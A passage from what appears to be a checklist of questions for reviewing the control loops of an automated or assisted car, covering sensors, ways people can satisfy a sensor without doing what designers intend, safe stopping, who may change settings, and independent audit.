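3. What does each sensor physically measure, and what do the designers infer from it?
4. How can a person satisfy the sensor without doing what the designers want?
5. How long does each correction take, and how long does the danger last?
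6. Which measurements lead to no action?
7. Which other road users are controlling loops of their own, and can each side detect the other's mistakes?
8. If a correction fails, can the car reach a safe state, or does it stop in a traffic lane?
9. Who can change each reference during the trip, and how?
10. For each loop, which person understands when it fails and accepts that they must answer for it?
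11. Who checks whether the design itself is right, and can they read the data without the manufacturer's help?
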